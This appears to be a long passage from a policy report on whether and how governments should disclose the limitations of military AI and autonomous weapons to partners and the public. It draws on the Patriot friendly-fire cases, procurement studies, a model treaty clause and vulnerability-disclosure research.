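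Sponsors can make researchers less afraid to report limitations by setting aside money in the contract to investigate them, so that a group that finds one gets more work instead of less. The contract could also make a milestone depend on completing the planned tests, whatever the results. Some researchers might then exaggerate small faults to earn the extra money, but a sponsor can check an exaggerated fault more easily than it can discover an unreported one.

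Even when people are willing to report a limitation, the report can stall if nobody is clearly responsible for it. Suppose the university emails the snow record to the scientist who oversees its contract. She forwards it to the programme office, which asks the developer about it. The developer replies that its recogniser met the specification and that another company made the camera. That company has never seen the video. Nobody has warned the operators, even though everyone replied promptly. A programme can prevent this by making one person responsible for each report until engineers fix the limitation or a suitable official accepts the risk in writing. That person should also tell the researchers what happened, because researchers who hear nothing may not report again.

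A report can lose its most important detail before it reaches the operators. The clearest example involves an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the 1991 Gulf War, which GAO investigated the following year. (Different faults caused the later Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft.) A rounding error in the system's clock grew the longer the computer ran, until the radar searched for incoming missiles in the wrong place. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing a significant error after eight hours of continuous running. Officials assumed that American crews did not run the system for that long.

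Ten days later the office warned users that "very long run times" could cause targeting problems. The warning did not specify a number of hours. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the error. On 25 February the battery had been running for more than 100 hours when it failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day.

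Summaries could drop the conditions from the snow finding just as easily. The programme office might accurately report only the overall failure rate of 2% to its superiors. A briefing for commanders might then say that the recogniser meets its requirement, and the operators' handbook might advise caution in poor weather, although the sky may have been clear during the January flights. Whoever shortens a report should keep the condition, the number of trials and the consequence together, and ask the original testers to check the shortened version. Two sentences would be enough for the drone's operators: "Do not rely on release 3.2 when snow covers the ground. In 60 test runs it missed 14 vehicles and labelled four farm lorries as armoured vehicles."

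## Passing limitations to partner countries

An American handbook can include the two-sentence snow warning for American drone crews. Finnish crews flying the same drone, or British troops driving lorries underneath it, will see the warning only if an American official decides to send it abroad. The best-documented case of allies fighting beside an automated weapon with known faults is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

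### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire unless they stop it. Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on its way back to base, killing both crew. The computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April another Patriot unit, reacting to a ballistic missile that did not exist, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

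American testers had seen identification problems long before. An "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system sends a coded radio question to an aircraft, whose transponder should answer. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Secretary, found that the encrypted version, Mode 4, performed very poorly in Iraq. The board called this "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same thing, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army also acknowledged in a briefing that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier tests in the region. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's independent testing office, had reported in 1995 that the services' systems used different message formats and different methods of matching radar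 tracks.

Testers also knew that the automatic system sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of assessments for the Army Research Laboratory and reports that a series of operational tests had shown the problem. Engineers did not fully correct it, and the information never reached operator training or procedures. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test checked whether they could. Hawley writes that users either did not hear about the problem or heard and did little. Only the first would be a failure of disclosure, and he does not settle which it was. Hawley (2017) recalls in *Patriot Wars* that in 1992 he urged developers to be cautious about the automatic mode and wrote an unpublished paper on the subject, but "got nowhere".

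It is unclear what the United States had told Britain. Neither the Defense Science Board's public summary nor the British one records whether Britain received the exercise results, and the Board's full report is secret. British officials knew of the general problem. The National Audit Office's *Combat Identification* (2002) appeared a year before the war, and a note copied to the defence secretary before the invasion warned that the coalition had no coherent policy on identification. But an air planner needs much more specific information, such as how often a Patriot battery fails to recognise a friendly aircraft. Some partners also needed this information because they operated Patriots themselves. Four coalition countries supplied 22 of the roughly 60 units.

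The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles fitted a descending Tornado because they covered missiles from all over the world, although Iraq had only some of them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery crew could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit gave no warning, so the aircrew had no reason to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. A coroner later called the deaths "entirely avoidable", according to the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*.

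The Defense Science Board put more weight on how the Army ran the system. Patriot crews had trained to trust largely automatic software, which suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq they faced nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 coalition flights. Two aircraft were lost, or about one per 20,000 flights. By the rule of three, it would take some 60,000 flights without a shootdown to show that the risk was lower than that, so no exercise could have measured it directly. But exercises had repeatedly shown that aircraft failed to answer IFF, which was one of the causes of the losses. A warning to partners should therefore cover common component faults, even if the accident they could cause looks very unlikely.

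The F/A-18 was lost partly because of a precaution. After the first shootdown, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing. When the false missile track appeared, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because Patriot was still in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. An ally told only to keep its launchers on standby would have had the same vulnerability.

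The table separates the faults that a warning could have helped with from those that needed a redesign or better training.

| Fault | Kind of fault | What a warning could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode 4 often went unanswered | Design and upkeep, and also disclosure if allies lacked the exercise results | Led allies to check transponders in flight and plan safer return routes |
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Design | Led planners to route descending aircraft away from batteries |
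| Crews learned to trust the computer | Training | Little, unless the training changed too |
| Test results did not reach operator training | Disclosure within the US Army | Given crews a reason to doubt a label |
| The Tornado's transponder could fail silently | Design, on the British side | Nothing, if nobody knew |
| The battery lacked codes and communications equipment | Preparation in the field | Kept aircraft away until the equipment arrived |

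Better disclosure would not have been enough. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, three years after the problem became widely known, Hawley found that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The request to field the software then mostly ignored the human errors in the test results. An ally that read the request but not the test report would have thought the problem was solved.

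Information moved slowly even between close allies who wanted to share it. The Royal Air Force's investigators praised the US Army for its openness. Yet the inquiry took 12 months against a target of 14 weeks, according to the British Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* (2007). The delay came partly from a technical study of the transponder and partly from difficulty getting American data in a format that British systems could read. After an American aircraft attacked a British vehicle on 28 March 2003, Britain took 20 months to publish its findings, partly because it had to persuade the United States to declassify a report. The coroner in that case asked for the American rules of engagement and the pilots' training records and got neither, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soldier’s death under U.S. fire called criminal*. The Public Accounts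 Committee also found that the British database of friendly-fire incidents did not collect allies' rates.

### How a finding crosses a border

Governments usually share limitations through a bilateral research agreement. Two defence ministries sign a master agreement on security, ownership and use, then add an annex for each subject, such as sensors for small drones. Each annex lists the responsible official on each side and the laboratories that may take part. To send the snow record to Finland, the American official would first check that an annex covers the subject. A foreign disclosure officer would then check the classification and whether any company owns part of the data. If both approve, the record goes to the Finnish official, whose government promises not to pass it on without consent.

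These annexes generally permit officials to share information but do not require them to. Governments also expect a rough balance between what they give and what they get, so an official may hold back a useful result to trade later. The university that found the failure is not a party to the annex and may never hear whether Finland received the record. A Finnish university may get a summary from its own ministry without the video it would need to find the cause.

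In NATO's Science and Technology Organization, a typical task group meets for up to three years and then writes a report, which may be public or limited to governments. A group on recognition in winter could pool images from several countries and run each country's recogniser on all of them, which would show whether the snow failure affects only one product. University researchers usually see more through these groups than through the other channels, because they can join and handle the shared data themselves. But no country has to contribute embarrassing results, and a process that can take three years is far too slow for an urgent warning.

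NATO also writes standards, which each member adopts separately and sometimes with reservations. The standard for identification friend or foe (IFF) lets a British transponder decode an American radar's signal, but it did not help when the transponder had no power. A standard for reporting limitations could be more useful than another one for data links, because it would specify in advance what every record must contain. Universities can read many of the technical standards but seldom see how well each country's equipment meets them.

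In the first of their joint AUKUS trials, held in England in April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States flew a mixed swarm of drones that detected and tracked military vehicles. The teams retrained recognition models during flight and exchanged models between countries. In a trial in South Australia later that year, they subjected robotic ground vehicles to jamming, lasers and attacks on satellite navigation, with the stated aim of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The governments' announcements describe the tasks and equipment but give no detection rates and do not list the failures, so a country outside AUKUS learns little from them about what went wrong.

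Exchanging models matters a great deal for disclosure because a partner that holds the model can run its own tests instead of relying on a report. A university contracted for one component would normally get that component's logs. It might see its recogniser lose a vehicle but not be allowed to see that an ally's jammer was on at the time.

Release markings then limit who can receive a result. An American document marked "REL TO" may go only to the countries listed after those words, and one marked "NOFORN" may not go to any foreign recipient. If the snow record is releasable to Australia and Britain, a British engineer who copies a paragraph from it into a new report has to copy the restriction as well. A university researcher without a clearance can even lose access to their own finding if officials classify the final report. Intelligence agencies partly address this problem by writing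 a short passage, such as a warning, that officials can detach and send to more readers than the rest of the report, similar to the removable annex in American technical reports.

### What buyers ask for

Many countries will first encounter an AI system's limitations as customers. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) reports on an exercise that UNIDIR ran at five regional consultations in 2025. State delegations and some outside experts played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems. The first would jam enemy signals, the second was a swarm of surveillance drones or boats, and the third was software to help commanders make decisions, including on the use of force. For each system, every participant voted for three of ten possible safeguards. The table gives the simple average of the five regions' vote shares for seven of these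 safeguards.

| Safeguard | Jamming | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier answers for consistent reliability | 19% | 20% | 14% |
| Regular performance reviews | 16% | 17% | 13% |
| Regular legal reviews | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| Full access to information from before deployment, such as training data and tests | 12% | 15% | 13% |
| Supplier must disclose vulnerabilities found after the sale | 12% | 8% | 11% |
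| Independent third-party review | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Back door for the supplier to monitor the system | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Each voter had to pick three different safeguards, so none could get more than a third of the votes, and an even spread would give each 10%. Disclosure after the sale was therefore close to average. Participants cared more about whether the system worked than about whether the supplier told them when it did not, although a buyer can hardly enforce performance without that disclosure.

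The large regional differences are unreliable. For decision support, disclosure got 20% in the Asia-Pacific, more than any other safeguard, and 3% in Europe and North America. Afina gives no head counts, but the published percentages fit about 45 voters in Africa and only eight to eleven each in Latin America and in Europe and North America. That 3% was probably one vote. Afina warns against reading the results as regional positions. With groups this small, they are better treated as a record of what some officials thought of in a hurry.

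Many participants also asked to take over all maintenance from the supplier, then admitted that they lacked the staff to do it. They saw that outside reviewers could supply expertise but worried about confidentiality.

Four of the consultations went on to review an incident (Europe and North America ran out of time). The AI system had worked as intended but still caused unintended harm, and then it malfunctioned. Participants wanted governments to suspend the system at once, send in forensic investigators and talk to neighbouring states and allies. Buyers from the Global South were especially concerned about liability after the sale, because they might have no legal way to pursue a foreign supplier. Nobody voted on these measures, so they are not ranked.

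In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) say a buyer's best opportunity to make such demands is before it invites bids, when it can write requirements specific enough to test. The contract can then specify what the supplier must deliver and prove, including its test results, and who is responsible for which failures. They want governments to publish their expectations on acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documents and test methods. They also think buyers need to be able to test suppliers' claims themselves.

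That last demand is the hardest for a small country, for the reason the UNIDIR participants gave. Several small buyers could share a test team. Continuous updates are another difficulty. Goussac and Boulanin note that some suppliers now sell AI as a service and keep changing it, while traditional procurement assumes a finished product. A buyer that tested release 3.2 in January may be flying release 3.5 by March. Goussac and Boulanin drew on documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and found it difficult to establish how states that are speeding up procurement apply their commitments on responsible AI. Their study shows what buyers could ask for but provides little evidence on whether suppliers agree to it.

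### What a collaboration agreement has to settle

Partners that develop a system together can settle these matters before a failure causes a dispute. They should start by agreeing on common test conditions and on what counts as a failure. From the same 60 runs over snow, a country that counts both missed and misidentified vehicles would report a failure rate of 30%, while one that counts only misidentified vehicles would report 7%. The partners could agree on a core set of conditions that they all test in the same way, and each could add tests for its own climate.

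A country that shares an autonomous military system should also have a duty to warn its partners of safety limitations by a deadline. If the period begins only when engineers confirm the cause, it may never begin, but starting it at the first odd result would send partners many false alarms. A reasonable compromise is to send a short warning quickly when people could get hurt, label the cause as unconfirmed, and send the full record later.

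A partner's right to repeat a developer's tests can take several forms. Watching the trial takes little effort but shows the partner only what the developer chose to run. Raw data lets the partner check the arithmetic and look for patterns the developer missed. Giving the partner the model allows new tests in new conditions, but the developer may reasonably fear that the partner will copy it. The developer could instead keep the model on its own computer, let the partner submit video, and return the labels. The partner would then have to show the developer its own footage, which may be secret too.

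Sharing limitations with third countries is the most awkward part, because research agreements normally require the originator's consent before anyone passes information on, and a request can go unanswered while troops deploy. The partners could approve a list of countries in advance, or treat a few days without a reply as consent to share only the warning. Published findings need no consent. For example, The Cove, an Australian Army website, has drawn lessons from the Tornado shootdown about the digital links that the Patriot crew lacked.

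### A model clause

A clause that covers these points could be quite short:

> A participant that learns of a limitation that could injure people or cause an attack on the wrong target shall warn every other participant within 72 hours, even if it does not yet know the cause. The warning shall state the software release, the conditions, the number of trials and failures, and any precaution. The participant shall send the full test record within 30 days, and if it withholds part of the record, it shall say so and give its reasons. Any participant may repeat the test, and whoever controls the system shall provide a practical way to do so within 90 days. A recipient may pass the warning, but not the test record, to any state whose forces will use the system or operate near it. These duties last as long as any participant uses the system.

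Suppose that the United States, Britain and Finland sign this, and that two years later Estonia buys the drone with release 4.1, which engineers have retrained on snow scenes. Estonia is not a participant. Paragraph 4 allows the others to warn it but does not oblige them to, and the seller has an obvious reason to stay quiet. The seller might also regard the old warning as closed because release 4.1 flew over snow 60 times without a failure, although Estonia could still have ten failures in 200 winter flights. The clause therefore needs another paragraph:

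> 6. Before a participant transfers the system to another state, or approves a transfer, it shall give that state every warning, including those it considers resolved, with the evidence that they are resolved. That state then has the same rights and duties as a participant.

Estonia would now learn of the snow failure before signing and could ask for a winter trial or a lower price. If its crews found in January that release 4.1 also fails in falling snow, a condition the original team never tested, they would have to warn the other three countries within 72 hours.

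The clause still has gaps. If Estonia buys a ground vehicle from another company that uses the same recogniser, the clause does not apply unless it defines "the system" to include every product built on the same trained model. An agreement between governments also does not bind a company or a university, so each government has to put matching terms in its contracts. The participants would need advance approval to send warnings, because getting an export licence could take several times the 72 hours allowed. The clause also does not require anyone to look for limitations. A participant can avoid awkward warnings by stopping its tests, so the agreement should also specify a minimum set of tests for each new release.

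### Why states hold back

Companies often keep quiet about limitations to protect a commercial advantage. A company that admits its drone has a 30% failure rate over snow may lose a sale to a competitor whose drone has never flown over snow. That would be unfair, but the buyer can prevent it by asking every bidder for the same tests. Companies have a better case for withholding training methods and source code, because a crew doesn't need them to avoid using the drone in snow.

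Governments also worry that disclosing a fault will weaken their bargaining position. A customer that knows about the fault will want a discount, and an ally may question the seller's claims about its other weapons. But a customer that discovers the fault after delivery will also want a discount, and will have much more reason to doubt everything else the seller told it. Silence makes more sense when the seller can fix the fault before delivery and does so.

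Fear of leaks is the most serious reason not to share a limitation. Each additional government gives an enemy more people and computers to target, and some partners protect secrets poorly. An enemy who saw even the short snow warning would know when to move its vehicles. But some limitations are much more dangerous to leak than others. Patriot's trouble with IFF mainly endangered friendly aircraft, and Iraq could have done little with the information because its air force did not fly during the invasion. The exact criteria for classifying a missile would have been far more useful to an enemy. The Ministry of Defence later published the finding that those criteria were too broad but did not publish the criteria themselves, and allied planners could have had the same information before the war.

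Silence about a system's limitations does military harm beyond the three deaths. In another 2003 incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. According to Government Executive, the battery's crew had taken cover and left it in automatic mode, and its radar had identified the F-16 as hostile. Allies who suspect a fault but do not know its extent may keep all their aircraft away from a battery, and so lose its protection, when switching on a second IFF mode might have been enough.

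Governments should normally warn partners about a system's safety limitations if the partners' forces will use it or operate near it, and should have to justify any exception. This default should not extend to the full test record, which would help an enemy more than a warning would and which most crews don't need. Partners that have to repair or certify the system do need the record, and a government that doesn't trust them with it should consider carefully whether to sell them the weapon.

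## Judging whether publication lowers or raises risk

A published warning is sure to reach the enemy, whereas a warning to a partner government only might leak. But publication also reaches engineers who may know how to fix the fault and troops whom no official thought to tell. Whether publication makes people safer depends a good deal on the fault.

### The case for openness

Publication lets more people look for a fault and repair it. The developers of the fictional recogniser may have nobody who has worked with winter images, while a civilian group that maps snow from the air may have dealt with the same problem years ago. The sponsor can't privately ask that group for help if it doesn't know the group exists.

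Users can also learn from publication what official channels fail to pass on, as happened with Patriot's test results. Crews who read in a newspaper that their recogniser labels farm lorries as armoured vehicles will probably check a label before acting on it, regardless of what is in their handbook.

Publishing a failure can help other teams avoid repeating it. Different recognisers can share a weakness, as the radar networks did, so a developer who reads about one failure has a reason to check for it. If no team discloses its failures, each has to find the problem separately, and some will find it through an accident.

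Openness also makes it harder for an institution to leave a known fault unfixed. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, argued that organisations without competitors, notably government agencies, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. An official who hides a limitation avoids being questioned about it at a hearing, while the soldiers who use the system bear the risk.

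*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a democratic argument about risk that also favours openness. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. The public can hardly decide how much risk to accept from a weapon if nobody tells them how it fails.

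### The case against

Rival armies read published research. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an article in Homeland Security Affairs, describes collecting information from open sources as an established intelligence method and warns that far more people can now obtain and spread sensitive material. A record of a system's limitations is unusually easy for an enemy to use, because exploiting a weakness such as the snow failure may take no technical skill.

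Weapons are also slow to fix. A phone company can send a repair to most of its customers within days. To repair the recogniser, engineers have to collect winter images, retrain the model and fly it over snow hundreds of times to test it. After officials approve the new release, it still has to be installed on drones in several countries. The enemy could have the whole winter to exploit the fault. Most outside researchers could not shorten that time much, because they have neither the model nor the military footage.

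Publication may also weaken deterrence. A state considering an invasion might hold back because it expects drones to find and destroy its vehicles. If it reads that the drones often fail over snow, it might invade in winter. Publication would then have led to a war, which is far worse than any accident the warning could have prevented.

This last argument is difficult to test, since nobody can observe the wars that deterrence prevented. It also leaves out the effect of secrecy on the drones' owner. A government that doesn't know about the fault may promise to defend an ally in winter with drones that can't do it. But a government can correct its overconfidence by telling its commanders about the fault without telling the enemy. Supporters of secrecy can argue that private warnings would provide most of the other benefits of openness too, so their case depends on whether those warnings reach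 the people who need them.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The best-known argument against relying on secrecy came from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who set out six principles for army ciphers in 1883. One was that the system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, a setting that users can easily change, has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this principle to "the enemy knows the system being used."

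Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, explain how this became the prevailing view in computer security and ask what AI researchers can learn from it. They accept that hiding the details of a well-designed system can make an attacker's job harder. But depending on secrecy is dangerous, because designers feel safer than they are and lose the criticism that would have improved the design. Hiding a flaw also leaves it in place for someone else to find.

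For that reason, Hall and colleagues defend papers that describe attacks on real systems, if the papers offer some further insight or remedy and the developers learn of the attacks first. They also repeat the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that opening up a program's code makes it safer only if people study the code and the developers promptly fix the flaws that turn up.

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is known, is a good test of a weapon's design. An enemy will eventually capture a drone, so a recogniser that works only while its training data stays secret is not ready for war. The principle is less helpful once an army has fielded a recogniser that fails this test. Users can replace a leaked cipher key, but the recogniser has no equivalent, so if its weakness over snow leaks, the army has to retrain the model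 or stop flying over snow.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Swire's 2001 draft argues that secrecy protects best against a first attack, and less well when attackers can try repeatedly and share what they learn. Its example is a pit covered in leaves, with a sharpened stake at the bottom. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if he survives and warns his friends, they will walk round it. An army attacking a base may get only one attempt, whereas hackers can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort, or buy a program and study it at home.

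Keeping a weapon's weakness secret is most useful at the start of a war and becomes less useful as the fighting goes on. In peacetime an enemy has few chances to discover that a drone's recogniser fails over snow, but in a long war it will see the drones every day, recover wrecks and notice which of its lorries survive.

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Rating each as high or low gives four cases.

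| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

In the open-source case, disclosure tells attackers little they couldn't find out themselves, and it improves the design and spreads good defences to other users. In the military case, disclosure helps the enemy and adds little to the defence, because an army knows who its own people are and can order them to adopt better defences. For example, a commander can tell the sentries about a gap in the fence without telling anyone else. In the information-sharing case, both attackers and defenders would gain a lot from disclosure, so defenders try to tell one another without telling attackers.

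Many limitations of weapons belong under information sharing rather than the military case. Swire bases the military case on a chain of command that reaches all the defenders, and autonomy research often lacks one. Those who could fix the snow failure, or who need to know about it, include a university, a British camera company, a Finnish institute and perhaps a future buyer in Estonia. No commander can give orders to all of them. Under information sharing, the natural choice is to warn a limited group.

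### Shevlane and Dafoe on attackers and defenders

Swire was writing mainly about computer security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) compare several sciences and ask what makes a published result more useful to attackers or to defenders. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating program that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse. Researchers on both sides borrowed their arguments from software security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied.

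To judge how much publication would help attackers, they first ask which attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers. They then ask which attackers could understand the publication and use it. Publication makes the most difference to attackers who could use a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. For the snow failure, this group is very large, because exploiting it only requires waiting for snow. A method for designing camouflage that defeats one particular model would help fewer enemies, because applying it takes expertise.

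Similar questions apply to defenders, along with questions about the remedy, such as how many more people would work on the problem after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. Developers can usually repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair over the internet. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a large building could work out the master key that opens every door. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Even a perfect remedy would have required someone to visit buildings all over the world.

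A recogniser has something in common with both the software and the locks. Its repair is software, which engineers can copy at no cost, but they have to test it in flight and install it on equipment that may be in a war zone. A limitation is closer to the software case if it needs only a changed setting, and closer to the locks if it needs a new sensor.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that people could misuse will often do security more harm than good, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This conclusion doesn't apply directly to disclosing limitations, because they were mainly concerned with people who use AI to attack society, for instance by imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone, and society can't easily stop trusting voices. An attacker who exploits a limitation is targeting someone else's AI system, which its owner can change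 or switch off. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend their framework to unintended harm and point out that in such cases researchers can fix the technology itself, before publishing if necessary.

They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group would soon have published the same result. If every group reasons this way, all of them publish and none feels responsible. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. In military autonomy, this question also gives researchers a reason to disclose failures. One laboratory that hides one failure does little damage, but if every laboratory did so, each new programme would start without knowing about the others' mistakes.

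### An illustrative model of expected loss

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) observes that Swire's model has no numbers, only rankings of high and low. Invented numbers can show how the effects trade off. Suppose that

expected loss = (1 − *f*)(*qL* + *A*)

Here *f* is the chance that engineers fix the fault in time, in which case there is no loss. If they don't, the enemy exploits the fault with probability *q* and causes a loss of *L*. *A* is the expected accidental harm, such as attacks on farm lorries, from an unfixed fault regardless of what the enemy does.

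Let *L* be 100 units and *A* be 20. Suppose that if the team stays silent, the chance of a fix, *f*, is 0.3 because few people are working on the fault, and the chance of exploitation, *q*, is 0.4 because the enemy may discover the fault anyway. The expected loss is then 0.7 × (0.4 × 100 + 20), or 42. Publication doubles the chance of a fix to 0.6 but raises the chance of exploitation to 0.9. Restricted disclosure reaches most of the people who can help, with a small risk of leaks. The last row of the table shows what happens if it reaches too few of these people.

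| Choice | *f* | *q* | Loss if *A* = 20 | Loss if *A* = 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | 0.3 | 0.4 | 42 | 70 |
| Publication | 0.6 | 0.9 | 44 | 60 |
| Restricted disclosure | 0.55 | 0.45 | 29 | 47 |
| Restricted disclosure with few fixes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 42 | 68 |

Silence and publication are almost equally good when *A* is 20. Publication becomes better once *A* passes about 27, or if the enemy's chance of exploiting a secret fault is 0.43 instead of 0.4. No intelligence service can estimate such a probability to within three percentage points, so two experts could agree on everything else and still disagree about whether to publish.

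Restricted disclosure does much better than publication or silence, but only if it leads to repairs. If *f* falls to 0.35, restricted disclosure does no better than silence, and when *A* is 60 it does worse than publication. *f* could easily fall that low if the sponsor tells three cleared officials, none of whom can retrain a model. Leaks matter less in this example. With *f* at 0.55 and *A* at 20, *q* would have to rise from 0.45 to about 0.73 for silence to do as well.

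The formula assumes that a fix is complete. It leaves out deterrence, the benefit to other programmes, and any harm that occurs before the fix arrives. It also measures dead civilians and lost battles in the same units. Engineers can estimate some of the probabilities, but deciding how much *A* should count against *L* is the kind of judgement that Starr thought belonged to society.

The most doubtful assumption is that *A* stays the same whatever the team does. A warning can prevent accidents even when nobody can repair the fault, and it may be the only protection users have. Suppose that *f* is zero for every choice and *A* is 20. Total harm is then 60 under silence and 65 under restricted disclosure, because disclosure adds a risk of leaks. But if crews who know about the snow failure stop relying on the labels and cut accidental harm by half, the total under restricted disclosure falls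 to 55.

Economists have built more realistic models of the same choice. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) model a public body that decides how long to give a software company to fix a flaw before publishing it. The company responds to the deadline, so the chance of a fix depends on the threat of publication as well as on who knows about the flaw. An early version of their work concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant publication was best.

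### What happened when software flaws became public

Most of the evidence on disclosure comes from software, because it has thousands of known flaws and attacks on them leave traces. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, examined how quickly companies released patches, or updates that repair flaws. They combined records from CERT, an American centre that collects reports of flaws and warns the public, with those of SecurityFocus, a security website. Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a missing patch at any given moment. This supports the assumption that publication raises *f*, at least for companies whose customers can learn of the flaw and switch to another product.

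The effect on attacks is less clear. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tracked attacks on 328 flaws using 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so almost any traffic they receive is suspicious. The study covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. On average, flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or published flaws without a patch.

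Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Attacks also fell when a company patched a flaw that was already public. But they jumped when it patched a secret one, presumably because the patch showed attackers where to look, and then gradually declined. The same could happen with a weapon. If the developer sends five countries an update described as "improved recognition over snow", anyone who sees the note learns what was wrong with the previous release.

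The estimates for secret flaws rest on only 38 cases in the first period and five in the last. Honeypots also mostly attract attackers who scan the internet for any vulnerable machine. As Arora and colleagues acknowledge, honeypots can't provide insight into attacks on a chosen organisation, which a hostile state would be more likely to attempt.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched 2008 to 2011 records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. Nobody had previously reported that attackers exploited 11 of the 18 before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of as much as 100,000.

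Both sides of the argument can cite this study. Secrecy didn't protect the early victims, who didn't know they were at risk. But 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied before disclosure, and publication brought in many more attackers. Some of the increase came from criminals repackaging the same attack in new files, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains most of it. Damage also doesn't necessarily rise as much as attacks do, because users can install a patch once one exists.

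The study can't show how often a secret flaw stays secret, because it includes only flaws that attackers had already found. According to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), the American research organisation RAND instead studied more than 200 flaws that developers did not know about or had not fixed, after obtaining rare access to the data. RAND estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. At that rate, most flaws would stay secret for years, and an enemy is less likely to find one independently than supporters of openness often assume. However, the data predates AI tools that search code for flaws, so secrets probably don't last as long now.

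*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws published immediately with flaws first disclosed to a limited group. Immediate publication did not change the total number of attacks, but attacks began sooner and reached more of the target population. The effect was greater when many flaws came out at once and defenders were busy. Earlier attacks would matter a great deal for a weapon that takes months to repair.

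Weapons may differ from publicly available software in ways that favour secrecy. They take longer to fix, and one successful attack can kill people. The enemy is also likely to be a state that reads technical papers carefully, so publication can do harm without attracting thousands of criminals. That state has few chances to test an attack before a war, so a flaw should stay secret longer than it would in a program that anyone can download.

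Other differences favour openness, or at least reduce the value of the software evidence for either side. A software company fixes a public flaw partly because it fears losing customers, while a weapons developer may have only one customer, which already knows about the fault and has accepted it. Publicity might then have little effect, or it might work through Congress instead of the market. Software studies also count attacks and patches, and have no equivalent of a drone misidentifying a farm lorry when no enemy is involved. They provide some evidence about *f* and *q* but almost none about *A*, which determines whether silence or publication ranks higher in the illustrative model.

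### Whether military AI threatens open research

Restricting one finding may also affect how freely people can do AI research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that military AI endangers this freedom because the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small. For example, a better way to recognise lorries helps both motorway operators and drone squadrons. Governments therefore have a reason to control civilian papers and the movements of the people who write them. Officials who can't tell which results matter for security may restrict too many as a precaution. A university laboratory that accepts classified funding may also have to limit publication and work with fewer foreign colleagues.

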